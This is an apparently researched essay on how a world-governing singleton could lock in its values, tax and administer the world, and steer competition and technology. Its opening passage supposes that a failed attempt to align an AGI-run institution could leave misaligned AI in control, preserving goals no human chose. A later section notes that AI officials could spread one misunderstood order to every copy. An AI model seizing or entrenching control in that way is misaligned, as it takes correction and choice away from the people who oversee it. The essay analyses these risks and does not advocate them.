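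The scheme also requires the institution to give its AI systems the right goals, and nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, even in the easier version of the problem that a dominant institution would face. Finnveden and colleagues think failure would more likely leave misaligned AI in control than leave the world carrying on as it does today. Such a system could then use the same methods to preserve goals that no human had chosen.

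### The cost of standing still

Resetting a mind may wrong it if it can suffer. Resetting people would repeatedly erase their memories, and some tests would put them through thousands of distressing situations. Finnveden and colleagues accept that AI systems might deserve moral concern too. They think it may be possible to design AI systems that resets wouldn't harm, but they don't say how to confirm this. They also point out that an unscrupulous institution could use these methods anyway, so the moral objection is a reason to avoid the scheme but doesn't make it less feasible.

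An institution that prevents all change in its values would also keep its founders' mistakes. If a government had used these methods to preserve the common values of 1700, slavery might still be legal in much of the world. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a good institution might resist all change except from a few sources it approves of, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. It would then need a procedure for revising its aims.

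Preventing drift is easier if the institution doesn't care about moral progress, because it can refuse to consider new arguments. If it does want to learn, it has to let its judges hear arguments that might change their minds, and it can't always know in advance whether the change will be an improvement. All institutions willing to think hard about ethics might eventually reach similar conclusions, in which case only those that refused to do so could keep very different values.

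Robin Hanson doubts that people can expect their values to last. His *On Value Drift* (2018) argues that values have changed throughout history in something like a random walk, with no obvious limit to how far they can drift. In a simple random walk, the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of time, so values would move about ten times as far in 10,000 years as in 100. People who care about the future only if it shares their values should therefore expect disappointment, unless someone finds a way to control the drift.

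In the past, cultures with harmful customs tended to lose out to others, which limited how far such customs could spread. Hanson argues in *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024) that this works less well now because there are fewer distinct cultures and they face less pressure, so harmful customs can last longer. His main example is falling birth rates. A singleton might make the problem worse, since it would have no outside rivals. If it allowed very different societies within its domain, it would have to decide which of their changes to permit.

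Values may also become less varied without anyone planning it. Tianyi Qiu, Zhonghao He and their colleagues argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users and then learn from what the users write. In records of real ChatGPT conversations, they found lasting drops in the diversity of ideas after the release of some new versions. The drops fit their theory, but other changes in the models or in who was using them might also explain them. If the theory is right, public opinion might stop changing under a singleton whose citizens all consulted the same few models, even if nobody had forbidden new ideas.

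### What is feasible and what is likely

*AGI and Lock-in* mainly claims that an AGI-based institution could pursue almost any purpose for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. This assumes that the institution starts out dominant, can make AI systems that share its goals and is willing to devote resources to testing and supervising them.

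Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storing information and resisting opponents solid. They are less sure about alignment and drift, because they can't identify and rule out every possible source of change. They are especially confident that stability is possible for millions of years on Earth, partly because an institution could achieve it by stagnating completely. They also think stability for a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible, leaving aside alien civilisations.

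Whether anyone will build such an institution is a separate question. Many people would hesitate to create something they couldn't alter if they changed their minds. Rival governments would also have to agree on its purpose, which Finnveden and colleagues consider a much bigger obstacle than the cost. But AI systems that could reliably enforce a compromise might make agreement easier, because no government would have to trust the others to keep their promises.

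Some leaders may want more stability just to protect themselves. If AI speeds up technological and political change, a person's lifetime could contain as many wars and revolutions as several centuries do now. Leaders might first make their institutions stable for a few decades, then for centuries as they learned how. This would produce the steadily falling risk that a very long-lived singleton needs, even if nobody had set out to build one. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, adds that people who no longer age could keep both their power and their views, and that a society able to design its successors could choose their values too.

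A small yearly chance of entering a permanently stable state would also add up. At 0.1% a year, the chance of entering one within a thousand years would be about 63%. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes value lock-in among the challenges rapid AI progress could bring, and warns that people may have to make several decisions of this kind in quick succession, with little time to think. A singleton's first leaders might then lock in its purpose before working out what it should be.

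### Signs that the purpose has changed

In an order run by humans, the official wording of its purpose may be the last thing to change. Observers would learn more from what the government spends money on, whom it promotes and whom it punishes. In 2018 Chinese police detained students from university Marxist societies who had supported factory workers trying to form a union in Shenzhen. The government was punishing people for acting on Marx's ideas, so its priorities had probably changed, even though its constitution still endorsed Marxism.

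A singleton run by machines could check for drift more directly, by starting an unchanged copy of the original mind and asking what it thinks of current policy. It could also track how often its judges disagree and how often they fall back on a safe but poor option. If both numbers keep rising, the world may have changed so much that it is no longer clear how to apply the founders' goals.

But the unchanged copy would object to improvements as well as mistakes. A mind from 1700 might be appalled that women vote and heretics go unpunished. Its reaction would be good evidence that values had changed, but the singleton would still have to decide whether to change them back.

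## Taxing, allocating territory and administering a whole world

Under Bostrom's definition, a singleton needs effective control over the major features of its domain as well as security against overthrow. A government that nobody can overthrow but that collects few taxes and settles few disputes would not qualify. A singleton has to get its decisions carried out in places its leaders will never visit, by people who may not want to cooperate.

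### Deciding and carrying out

In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Mann (1984) distinguishes two senses in which a state can be powerful. Despotic power is the range of actions a ruling elite can take without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. Mann imagines a Red Queen who can have anyone at hand beheaded but has difficulty reaching subjects who are out of sight.

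| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European kingdoms | Bureaucratic: today's capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial: ancient Egypt, Rome | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union |

A world empire like Rome's could be supreme, able to crush any revolt, but unable to steer its domain because it would depend on local landowners and priests to find out who lived where and what they could pay. According to Mann, no state before about 1850 could assess and tax people's income at source without the consent of the taxpayers or their neighbours and kin. States became able to do this as literacy spread, measures became standard and messages travelled faster.

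He also suggests that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably lost some infrastructural power through their despotism, since neither mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did. This is doubtful, because Mark Harrison's *The Economics of World War II* (1998) estimates that both spent a larger share of national output on the war in 1943 than Britain did.

The two kinds of power can also strengthen each other. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018) warns that infrastructural power can come to serve despotic ends, especially in wartime. A register that lets a singleton tax everyone fairly would also help it find anyone it wanted to arrest.

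### Making a society legible

James Scott used "legibility" to mean how far a society has been recorded and standardised so that a government can see and act on it. His *Seeing Like a State* (1998) begins with officials in late eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony who wanted to know how much revenue their forests would produce. They sorted trees by size, worked out how much wood a standard tree of each size contained, and used the totals to plan each year's cutting.

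Foresters then made the forests fit the tables. They replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, all the same age. The first crop grew very well, partly because it fed on soil the old forest had built up. Later crops did much worse, because the foresters had removed the undergrowth, dead wood and animals that kept the soil fertile, and because pests and storms did more damage to trees of the same species and age. Spruce takes about 80 years to mature, so most of the people responsible died before anyone could see the mistake.

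A singleton that made this kind of mistake might make it everywhere at once, leaving no untouched forest to compare with its own. But it would still have to simplify, because a tax office that tried to record everything about every farm would never finish and so could never send out bills.

AI could make much more of society legible to governments, though Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, expect a "legibility arms race". Governments could analyse huge amounts of data as it arrived, while citizens could use AI to build complicated financial structures or false identities. Better information also helps only if someone acts on it. Bullock and colleagues describe a trial in which a computer model flagged fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist, but the tax department was slow and inconsistent in following up because it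 had no clear procedure.

### What a world tax would require

To tax people, a government has to know who they are and what they earn, own or buy. Taxing them is much easier when someone other than the taxpayer supplies this information. The US Internal Revenue Service estimates that Americans fail to report only about 1% of wages, which employers report and withhold tax from, but about 55% of income that nobody else reports.

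A singleton could require employers and banks everywhere to report income and withhold tax, so it wouldn't need a tax collector in every village. This would work badly where few people have a formal employer. In 2018 the International Labour Organization estimated that two billion people, more than 60% of the world's workers, were in informal employment.

The amounts that existing authorities raise vary enormously. The last column applies each share to this year's projected world output of $126.3 trillion.

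| Authority | Share of output in its area | Same share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations, regular and peacekeeping budgets, 2024–25 | 0.007% | $9 billion |
| European Union, payments budget, 2025 | About 0.8% | $1 trillion |
| Average of 36 African countries, 2022 | 16% | $20 trillion |
| Average of OECD countries, 2023 | 34% | $43 trillion |
| France, 2023 | 44% | $56 trillion |

The UN's budgets come to just over a dollar per person a year. Even a world government as well funded as the EU couldn't pay for Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, which would cost $1.16 trillion. The government would also have to fund an army, courts and inspectors. A singleton therefore probably needs at least a few percent of world output, unless its member regions pay for most of its work.

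A singleton could not raise much money by charging everyone the same amount. Raising 34% of world output this way would take about $5,200 a person, which is more than India's output per person. If everyone paid the same percentage instead, Americans, who are 4% of the world's population, would provide about a quarter of the revenue, giving them an obvious reason to want to leave.

### Who collects the money

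The simplest way to raise money is to have regional governments hand it over, but this is also the easiest arrangement for them to defy. Under the Articles of Confederation, the American Congress could only ask the states for funds. According to Calvin Johnson's *Righteous Anger at the Wicked States* (2005), its 1786 request for $3.8 million brought in $663. The UN has a similar weakness. It sets members' dues mainly by national income, but its main penalty for not paying is to suspend a country's vote in the General Assembly once that country owes two years' contributions.

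The EU does better partly because its members also receive money from it. When Poland refused to pay fines the EU's top court imposed in 2021, the European Commission deducted them from Poland's EU funds. A singleton could do the same to a region that withheld its taxes, but only if the region received more than it paid. The richest regions would pay more than they received, so they would lose nothing by being cut off.

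Collecting directly from people and companies avoids this problem, and a singleton could stop companies from shifting profits to tax havens more easily than today's governments can. Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated in *The Missing Profits of Nations* (2023) that multinational companies moved 36% of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015. Havens can offer low rates because they are sovereign. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, but in January 2026 they agreed to exempt US-based multinationals from its main provisions. A singleton could apply one rule to every company, and no member would be strong enough to demand an exemption.

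Direct collection may still work better with local help. In Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, an experiment randomly assigned either state agents or local chiefs to collect property tax in each neighbourhood. Pablo Balán, Augustin Bergeron, Gabriel Tourek and Jonathan Weigel found in *Local Elites as State Capacity* (2022) that the chiefs raised 44% more revenue, apparently because they knew which households were likely to pay. The chiefs also took more bribes, so a world government that used people like them would gain local knowledge but also have more bribery.

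### Borders, rivers and the seabed

Allocating territory also starts with records. A singleton would need maps that everybody accepted, registers of who owned what, and measurements of shared resources such as rivers. The World Bank has estimated that only about 30% of the world's people have legally registered rights to their land. If officials registered everyone else's land in a hurry, they might assign it to people who could read the forms and leave out herders who used it for part of each year.

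The easiest way to deal with borders is to leave them alone. In 1964 the newly independent African states agreed to respect the borders they had inherited, however arbitrary, because reopening one would have invited claims on the others. A singleton would probably start the same way and settle in court only the borders that were unclear.

International courts can already decide such cases, but they rely on the losing side to comply. In 2002 the International Court of Justice awarded the Bakassi peninsula to Cameroon, but Nigeria began withdrawing its troops only in 2006, after further negotiations. China rejected a 2016 ruling against its claims in the South China Sea.

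Disputes inside a country can take just as long. Kansas sued Colorado in 1985 for taking too much water from the Arkansas River. The US Supreme Court found Colorado at fault in 1995, and Colorado paid about $34 million in damages in 2005. Much of the delay came from working out how much water was missing and what it was worth. But the two states never considered going to war over the water.

India's central government has a stronger power, because its parliament can redraw state borders by an ordinary majority. In 2014 it created the state of Telangana from part of Andhra Pradesh, although that state's legislature had rejected the plan. A singleton with this power could settle almost any territorial question, but its regions would have good reason to worry about who controlled the central legislature.

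Only a few bodies now allocate resources beyond national borders. The International Seabed Authority issues contracts to explore for minerals on the deep ocean floor, but the United States never joined it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under American law. A singleton would need to be able to stop a member from authorizing such mining on its own, with ships if necessary.

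### Hayek's argument about knowledge

Governments can record incomes and borders, but some useful knowledge may never reach them. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), during a debate over whether a socialist state could plan a whole economy. A planner would need to know what every person wants, what every machine can do and which trucks are half empty this afternoon. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) summarises his view that this knowledge is local and often tacit, meaning that people use it but can't put it into words. It also keeps changing, so a report may be out of date by the time it arrives.

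Hayek thought prices solved this problem. Suppose a tin mine closes, or someone finds a valuable new use for tin. The price rises, and users all over the world use less. They don't need to know why it rose, and no one has to work out who can most easily manage with less.

Oskar Lange proposed that planners could imitate a market by setting prices themselves, raising them when a good ran short and lowering them when there was a surplus. Communist countries based the prices in their trade with each other on those in capitalist world markets. A singleton that abolished markets everywhere would have no outside prices to copy.

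Hayek's argument counts against a world government that tries to run everything, but the definition of a singleton requires much less. It could leave most production to markets and confine itself to taxes, borders and dangerous technologies. It would still face a smaller version of the problem whenever it had to value something without a market price, such as a river or clean air.

### Whether AI changes the argument

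In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that advanced AI would weaken Hayek's case against central planning by turning tacit knowledge into data that a central office can store and copy, and by letting that office process far more data than any group of managers could. They give Walmart as an early example. From 1987 it linked its stores to headquarters by satellite, and central managers came to decide which goods each store would stock.

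Their model compares a company whose headquarters owns all its assets with one whose *N* local managers each own their own. Headquarters can handle only *K* of the assets at a time. Joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by *λ*, and a manager working without headquarters could get a fraction *α* of that value before the multiplication. If the managers are all alike, central ownership is certain to produce more when

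*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

When there are 1,000 managers, *α* = 0.5 and headquarters can handle only 100 assets, central ownership wins if joint direction multiplies the value of effort by about 15. If AI lets headquarters handle all 1,000, a multiplier of about 1.5 is enough. These thresholds are sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership might sometimes win with a lower multiplier.

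Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some knowledge may stay local. AI systems do worse in rare situations that their training data barely covers, and people may insist on human judges or doctors. Both authors expect such exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy if AI keeps improving.

Goldfarb's reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that headquarters has tacit knowledge too. A restaurant chain's central office knows about marketing and supply chains, while its branches often follow a manual. If AI made the central office's skills available to everyone, the branches could leave the chain and run themselves. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of firms can support sweeping conclusions about command economies.

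A June 2026 simulation appears to favour planning. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) compared a computer planner with simulated markets in artificial economies of 150 sectors. He scored each system on a combined measure of harms such as shortages, inequality and pollution. The planner's average loss was 0.10, against 0.31 for an ordinary market and 0.27 for an improved one.

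But Fernández Salguero warns that the design favoured the planner. Only the planner, not the firms, could use a full table of which industries supplied which others. In a typical run, about 41% of sectors had no firm, so the market could hardly supply them. The program also assumed that the planner never violated anyone's rights. The simulation is therefore almost no evidence of whether real planning would work.

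Hayek's defenders say that faster computers would not make central planning work. The AI company Thinking Machines agreed in July 2026, in a Wall Street Journal report that DBx (2026) quotes on the blog Café Hayek. The company said that planning fails because useful knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately", and that more intelligence doesn't change this. Boettke and Giguère, in *Markets and Machines*, deny that AI can replace the process by which markets discover information. Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* adds that someone has to tell an AI system which outcomes matter, and that people's preferences are hard to turn into an algorithm.

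The economist Acemoglu (2023) thinks AI may have changed the debate even if Hayek was right about decentralisation. He doubts that markets will keep information dispersed when the leading AI companies' business is to centralise it.

AI seems to have weakened the part of Hayek's argument about collecting and processing facts more than the part about incentives. A factory manager who knows that a planner will use his data to set next year's quota has a reason to understate what the factory can do. A planner with AI might catch more of these lies, but the manager might have AI to help him too.

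### What gets lost on the way down

Orders can also change as they pass from one official to the next. Oliver Williamson modeled this in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). He defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out, according to *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015). If this fraction is *a* at every step, a chain with *k* steps delivers *a*^*k* of the original intention.

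If each superior has ten subordinates, ten steps are enough to reach 10^10 people, more than the world's 8.3 billion. If each has 100, five steps are enough.

| Fraction carried out at each step | Ten subordinates each, ten steps | 100 subordinates each, five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 59% |
| 95% | 60% | 77% |
| 99% | 90% | 95% |

A superior with 100 subordinates can't supervise any of them closely, so the fraction carried out at each step would probably fall. If that fraction is 95% with ten subordinates, the shorter chain with 100 is still better as long as its fraction stays above about 90%.

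Information travelling upwards degrades in the same way. If reports lose 5% at each of ten steps and the resulting orders lose 5% at each step back down, about 36% remains after the round trip. Williamson cited an experiment in which 18 people copied a drawing of an owl, each from the previous person's copy, and the last drew a recognisable cat.

Other economists have disputed how far this limits size. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz argued in 1978 that the limit disappears if workers can't tell when someone is checking on them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject that argument and go further than Williamson, concluding from a simulation that every organisation eventually becomes impossible to control, even if nothing around it changes.

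This seems too strong, partly because governments can bypass most of the chain. Anyone can read a tax rate on a public website without ten officials passing it on, and an inspector can report straight to the capital. Organisations have also outgrown apparent limits on size. Canbäck wrote in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, a summary of his 2002 thesis, that no American business had more than a million employees or ten levels. Walmart now employs about 2.1 million people.

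The aligned AI officials that *AGI and Lock-in* describes would probably lose much less of an order's intention than human officials do, and one office could instruct millions of copies directly. If each step preserved 99.9% of the intention, a ten-step chain would deliver 99% of it. However, a misunderstood order would reach every copy just as reliably as a good one. Bullock and colleagues worry that one system used by many agencies could make harmful decisions on a large scale, and that nobody could deter it with punishment as they could a human official.

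### Kant's worry about size

Immanuel Kant thought a world government would be too large to work. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he wrote that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, and that a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. He preferred a federation of free states.

Imperial China gives him some support. Tuan-Hwee Sng argues in *Size and Dynastic Decline* (2014) that its emperors couldn't watch distant tax collectors closely enough to stop them extorting money for themselves. To avoid provoking revolts, the emperors kept official taxes low, which left the state weak.

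Size alone does not make government impossible, since China and India each govern more than 1.4 billion people. In Williamson's model, if each official has ten subordinates, a country of that size needs about 9.2 steps and the whole world about 9.9. If each step preserves 95% of the intention passed down to it, India's government would carry out about 62% of what its leaders intended, and a world government about 60%.

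This reply has limits, because neither China nor India runs everything from the capital. Local governments do about 85% of China's public spending, and India's states run their own police. A world government would also have to deal with many more legal systems and languages, and with regions that have fought each other within living memory. Modern communications have largely solved the problem of distance that worried Kant, but they help much less with these differences. Bostrom accepts that extra layers of bureaucracy would be a heavy burden for some singletons, and says that whether coordination is worth it depends on the singleton and the problems it has to solve.

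### Command, prices and federation

A singleton can govern with less knowledge if it chooses its methods carefully. Suppose two factories each emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant and the government wants to halve the total. Factory A can cut its emissions for $20 a tonne, and factory B for $80. If the government orders each to cut 50 tonnes, the total cost is $5,000.

If the government instead charges $50 for each tonne emitted, A stops polluting and B pays the charge. Total emissions still fall by 100 tonnes, but the cuts cost only $2,000. The government doesn't have to know which factory can cut more cheaply, but it does have to measure emissions and get the price roughly right. At $10 a tonne, neither factory would cut anything.

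Prices are a poor way to control dangers where a single violation is a disaster. A singleton would have to control these by command, for example by banning people from building nuclear weapons rather than charging them a fee. In a federation, the centre sets a goal and the regions decide how to reach it. This uses local knowledge but gives each region a chance to favour itself.

| Method | What the centre must know | Where it fits | How it tends to fail |
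|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Who must do what, and whether they did it | A few acts that are always unacceptable | Officials meet the target and miss its purpose |
| Rules with prices | The total harm, and how much each party causes | Many small harms with varying costs | The price is wrong, or people hide what they emit |
| Federation | Whether each region reached the goal | Services that depend on local conditions | Regions exaggerate their needs and enforce rules weakly |

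The EU's carbon market, which combined prices with federation, worked badly at first. Between 2005 and 2007, each country decided how many emission permits its industries would receive. Together the countries issued more permits than those industries needed, and the permit price fell almost to zero. From 2013 the EU set a single limit for all its members. By 2024, emissions from the power stations and factories in the scheme were about half their 2005 level, although cheaper renewable energy also helped.

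The EU's experience suggests letting regions decide how to meet a limit, but not how large their own share should be. Regions would accept this more readily if they trusted the constitutional constraints on the central government.

### False reports, evasion and informal economies

A singleton that has lost control of its administration may still receive good reports from it. In 1958, during China's Great Leap Forward, local officials competed to report record harvests. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, when the true figure was about 200 million, and took more grain than the countryside could spare. The famine that followed killed tens of millions of people. Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared showed in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (2015) that more people died in places that had produced more food per head. They blame a procurement system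 too rigid to adjust to each place's real harvest.

Independent measurements can reveal false reports. Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu found in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022) that when China replaced manual reporting of air pollution with automatic monitors, the recorded level of one major pollutant immediately rose by 35%. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite images of lights at night and estimated that autocracies exaggerate their yearly growth by about a third. A world government would have no foreign statisticians to check its figures, so it would need people inside its domain who could safely publish such comparisons.

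Tax evasion leaves traces too. If a region uses more electricity each year while its residents declare the same income, they are probably hiding some of what they earn. The same is true if people there pay for houses in cash. If evasion is rising everywhere, the rules may be too costly to obey. If it is rising in only one region, the officials there may be taking bribes or may have stopped trying to enforce the rules.

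Informal markets are harder to interpret, because they may supply what the government can't. After North Korea's food distribution system broke down in the 1990s, people survived largely by trading in illegal or barely tolerated markets. In November 2009 the government introduced a new currency and limited how much old money people could exchange, which wiped out many traders' savings. Prices soared, and some people protested openly. Within a few months the government had to let the markets reopen, because it still needed the traders to keep people fed. South Korean media reported that it executed the official in charge of the reform.

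## Controlling competition and the direction of technology

Even if everyone obeyed its laws, a world government could have little influence over what its society becomes, because any families, companies or AI systems that grow faster than the rest will eventually make up most of it. To steer the long-run future, a singleton therefore has to influence which of them grow, as well as give orders to those that exist now.

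### Futures that nobody chose

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future could still be good. The definition excludes compromises that leave everyone a bit dissatisfied and competition set up on purpose, such as a market or an election.

Assadi's main example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so their populations grew larger and they tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming too, so over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, even though early farmers ate worse and had more diseases.

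People may have had more choice than this suggests. David Graeber and David Wengrow argue in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021) that many societies grew some crops for centuries without depending on them, and that others gave up cereals after trying them. But almost none of these exceptions lasted, which is what matters for the long run.

Competition seems weaker today. Many countries, for example, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though it is generally safer, and they haven't lost their place in the world as a result. Assadi suggests that this freedom to choose inefficiently may be temporary. People are now rich enough to afford such choices, and technology changes so fast that selection has no time to finish at any one level. Both conditions could end if growth stops.

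Any of three conditions might prevent an evolutionary future:

- A world government could ban practices that bring profit or military strength but that people don't want.
- States could coordinate without a government above them. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along by one each day, and they enforced the system themselves.
- Defence could become so much easier than attack that communities could ignore their competitors, as the Andaman islanders could before farmers had ships able to reach them.

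States that coordinated closely enough to act as one agency would be a singleton. If defense were much easier than attack, a singleton could not exist, because any region could refuse its orders.

Assadi multiplies the chances that each condition will be absent, given that the others are absent, to get a minimum probability of an evolutionary future. If each chance is 60%, the minimum is about 22%. To bring it below 1%, someone would have to think each condition at least 78% likely to arise even if the others did not. This assumes that humanity survives and that competition always prevails if none of the conditions arises. The true probability could be higher, because a world government might not last. One that broke up after a million years would have lasted for only about a thousandth of the next billion years.

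### Minds that only work

Bostrom described some especially bleak evolutionary futures in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined a world of uploads, human minds running on computers, which could copy themselves far faster than people can raise children. Competition would favour whichever minds earned the most from the computing power they used.

In one scenario, uploads hand over more and more of their thinking to standard software that does it better, until nobody is conscious any more. In another, they stay conscious, but minds that work all the time outcompete those that spend time on art, jokes, love or conversation.

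Humans may enjoy these things partly because they helped our ancestors show off their health and intelligence to mates and allies. Bostrom doubts this would protect them, since digital minds might find ways to prove their abilities that use fewer resources. He argues that nothing guarantees evolution will keep producing beings we would value, though he doesn't predict either scenario. The first scenario also depends on whether a mind can do everything a conscious mind does without being conscious, which nobody knows.

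A country that restricted such minds on its own would fall behind countries that let them multiply. Bostrom concludes that the only remedy might be global control of the fitness function, the rule that determines which traits lead to more descendants or copies. He lists such control among the possible advantages of a singleton.

### Changing what succeeds

A singleton could change growth rates directly with taxes and subsidies. For example, it might tax minds that only work and subsidize those that also make music. However, it would have to measure the music it subsidized, and the minds would soon learn to satisfy that measure using as few resources as possible.

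Property rules can protect slow-growing groups without limiting anyone else's growth. If every person owned some land or computing power that they could never sell or lose, these groups could survive, though their share of the total would shrink as the total grew. They would depend on the singleton to keep enforcing their rights against a much larger majority.

Limits on reproduction are more direct and more intrusive. China restricted many couples to one child from about 1980 to 2015, yet its 2010 census found about 13 million people without household registration, many of them born in breach of the rules. Copies of digital minds should be easier to limit, because each needs a computer, and a singleton that already counted AI chips could require a licence for every copy. But someone with a hidden computer could make an illegal copy in minutes, and the copy would never need the schools or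 hospitals where an unregistered child might be discovered.

### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose one mind in a million belongs to a type that grows 1% a year faster than the rest. After *t* years its share of the population, *p*, is given approximately by

*p*/(1 − *p*) = 10^−6 × 1.01^*t*.

The type reaches half the population when the right-hand side equals 1, which takes ln(10^6)/ln(1.01) years, or about 1,400. Hardly anyone would notice it for most of that time, since it needs about 930 years to reach 1% of the population and then only another 460 to reach half. A singleton therefore has to watch growth rates, because a dangerous type's share can look harmless for centuries.

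If a new technology shifted the advantage to a different type every century, a type with a 1% lead each year would multiply its relative numbers by only about 2.7 before losing that lead. A singleton that stopped technological change but allowed free competition would give the leading type time to take over. Much faster selection is also possible. If minds that copied themselves quickly had an advantage of 1% a day, they would grow from one in a million to half the population in under four years.

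A levy that exactly cancelled the type's 1% growth advantage would keep its share at one in a million. But suppose a tenth of the type evades the levy, and their descendants do too. These evaders start at one in ten million and keep the full advantage, so they reach half the population after about 1,600 years. The levy delays this outcome by only about 230 years, even though nine tenths of the type paid it in full.

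Evasion matters much less if it isn't inherited. If every member has a 10% chance of evading the levy each year, the type keeps an average advantage of only about 0.1%.

| Who pays the levy | Years until the type reaches half the population |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,400 |
| Everyone | Never |
| Everyone, but each member evades it one year in ten | 13,800 |
| Nine tenths always pay, one tenth and their descendants never do | 1,600 |

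A singleton should therefore worry more about a small group that never pays than about occasional cheating by everyone. It could stop the group's share from growing by finding about 1% of the evaders each year and making them and their descendants pay from then on. Its inspectors would have to keep improving, though, because the evaders who were best at hiding would leave the most descendants.

### Which technologies to slow

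New technology can change which types succeed, so a singleton also has to decide what people may invent. The broadest option is relinquishment, a general halt to technological development, which Bostrom rejects as a catastrophe in itself. He counts institutional designs and scientific ideas as technologies, so a halt would also prevent the singleton from improving its own methods.

Bans on particular lines of research would have far smaller drawbacks. Bostrom's example is laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that might use less energy and space than existing methods. This would make nuclear power slightly cheaper but a bomb programme easier to hide. Global Laser Enrichment, a company in North Carolina, is developing the technology.

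Secrecy is a weak substitute for a ban. In early 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish work on nuclear chain reactions, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris went ahead. American physicists began withholding such papers in 1940. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the papers had stopped appearing, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin in 1942 urging him to build a bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, and Bostrom writes that without its spies it would have done so no more than a year or two later.

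Unlike Szilard, a singleton would have no foreign laboratories to worry about, but it would share his problem of how much to tell scientists. They may ignore a ban if they don't understand its purpose, but explaining the danger could show them what to build.

Differential technological development means slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. It can help even if every possible technology will eventually exist, because the order in which they arrive matters. A vaccine, for example, saves more lives if it is ready before the disease spreads. Bostrom recommends speeding up work on monitoring disease outbreaks and detecting secret weapons programmes.

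To steer technology well, a singleton's planners must know roughly where each line of research will lead. This is difficult because, as David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), a technology is easiest to change when it is new, before anyone knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, too many people depend on the technology to change it easily.

### CFCs and Japanese guns

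Assadi cites the campaign against CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, as an example of successful coordination without a world government. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases could damage the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and later to phase them out. Every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty, which restricts trade in these gases with countries that stay out. Rich countries have helped poorer ones pay for substitutes.

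Some producers did cheat. Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) that CFC-11 emissions had risen since about 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities then acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

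The ban on CFCs had unusual advantages. Fairly few companies made the chemicals, those companies could sell substitutes, and scientists could detect illegal emissions from hundreds of miles away. A singleton that banned a computer algorithm might have none of these advantages.

Japan is the usual example of a country that gave up a weapon. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, Japanese smiths copied them, and by the end of the century Japanese armies were using them in huge numbers. Noel Perrin argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868, brought the country back to using swords by restricting gunmaking to licensed smiths and ordering fewer and fewer guns.

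Historians have disputed much of this. In *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), David Howell showed that despite the shoguns' controls, guns remained common in the countryside, where farmers used them against animals that ate their crops. Japan had also largely stopped fighting wars, which may explain better than any ban why its rulers bought fewer guns and did little to improve them.

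Whatever the reason, Japan's weapons fell far behind those of Europe and America. When American warships arrived in 1853, the shogunate couldn't drive them away, and the next year it signed a treaty opening two ports. Japan's restraint had lasted only while foreign powers left the country alone. A singleton would have no foreign powers to fear, so its restraint could last longer. But a secret laboratory in its domain might develop weapons that the singleton couldn't resist.

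### Permit innovation or forbid it?

Any invention a singleton permits could help someone challenge it. Bostrom suggests that an agency with a technological lead could use that lead to stop others from catching up, especially in fields essential to its security. Baruch proposed a version of this when he called for a monopoly on research into atomic explosives.

But a singleton can't always tell in advance which fields are essential. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, a founder of nuclear physics, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Szilard read about the speech in the newspaper, then thought of the chain reaction while out on a walk.

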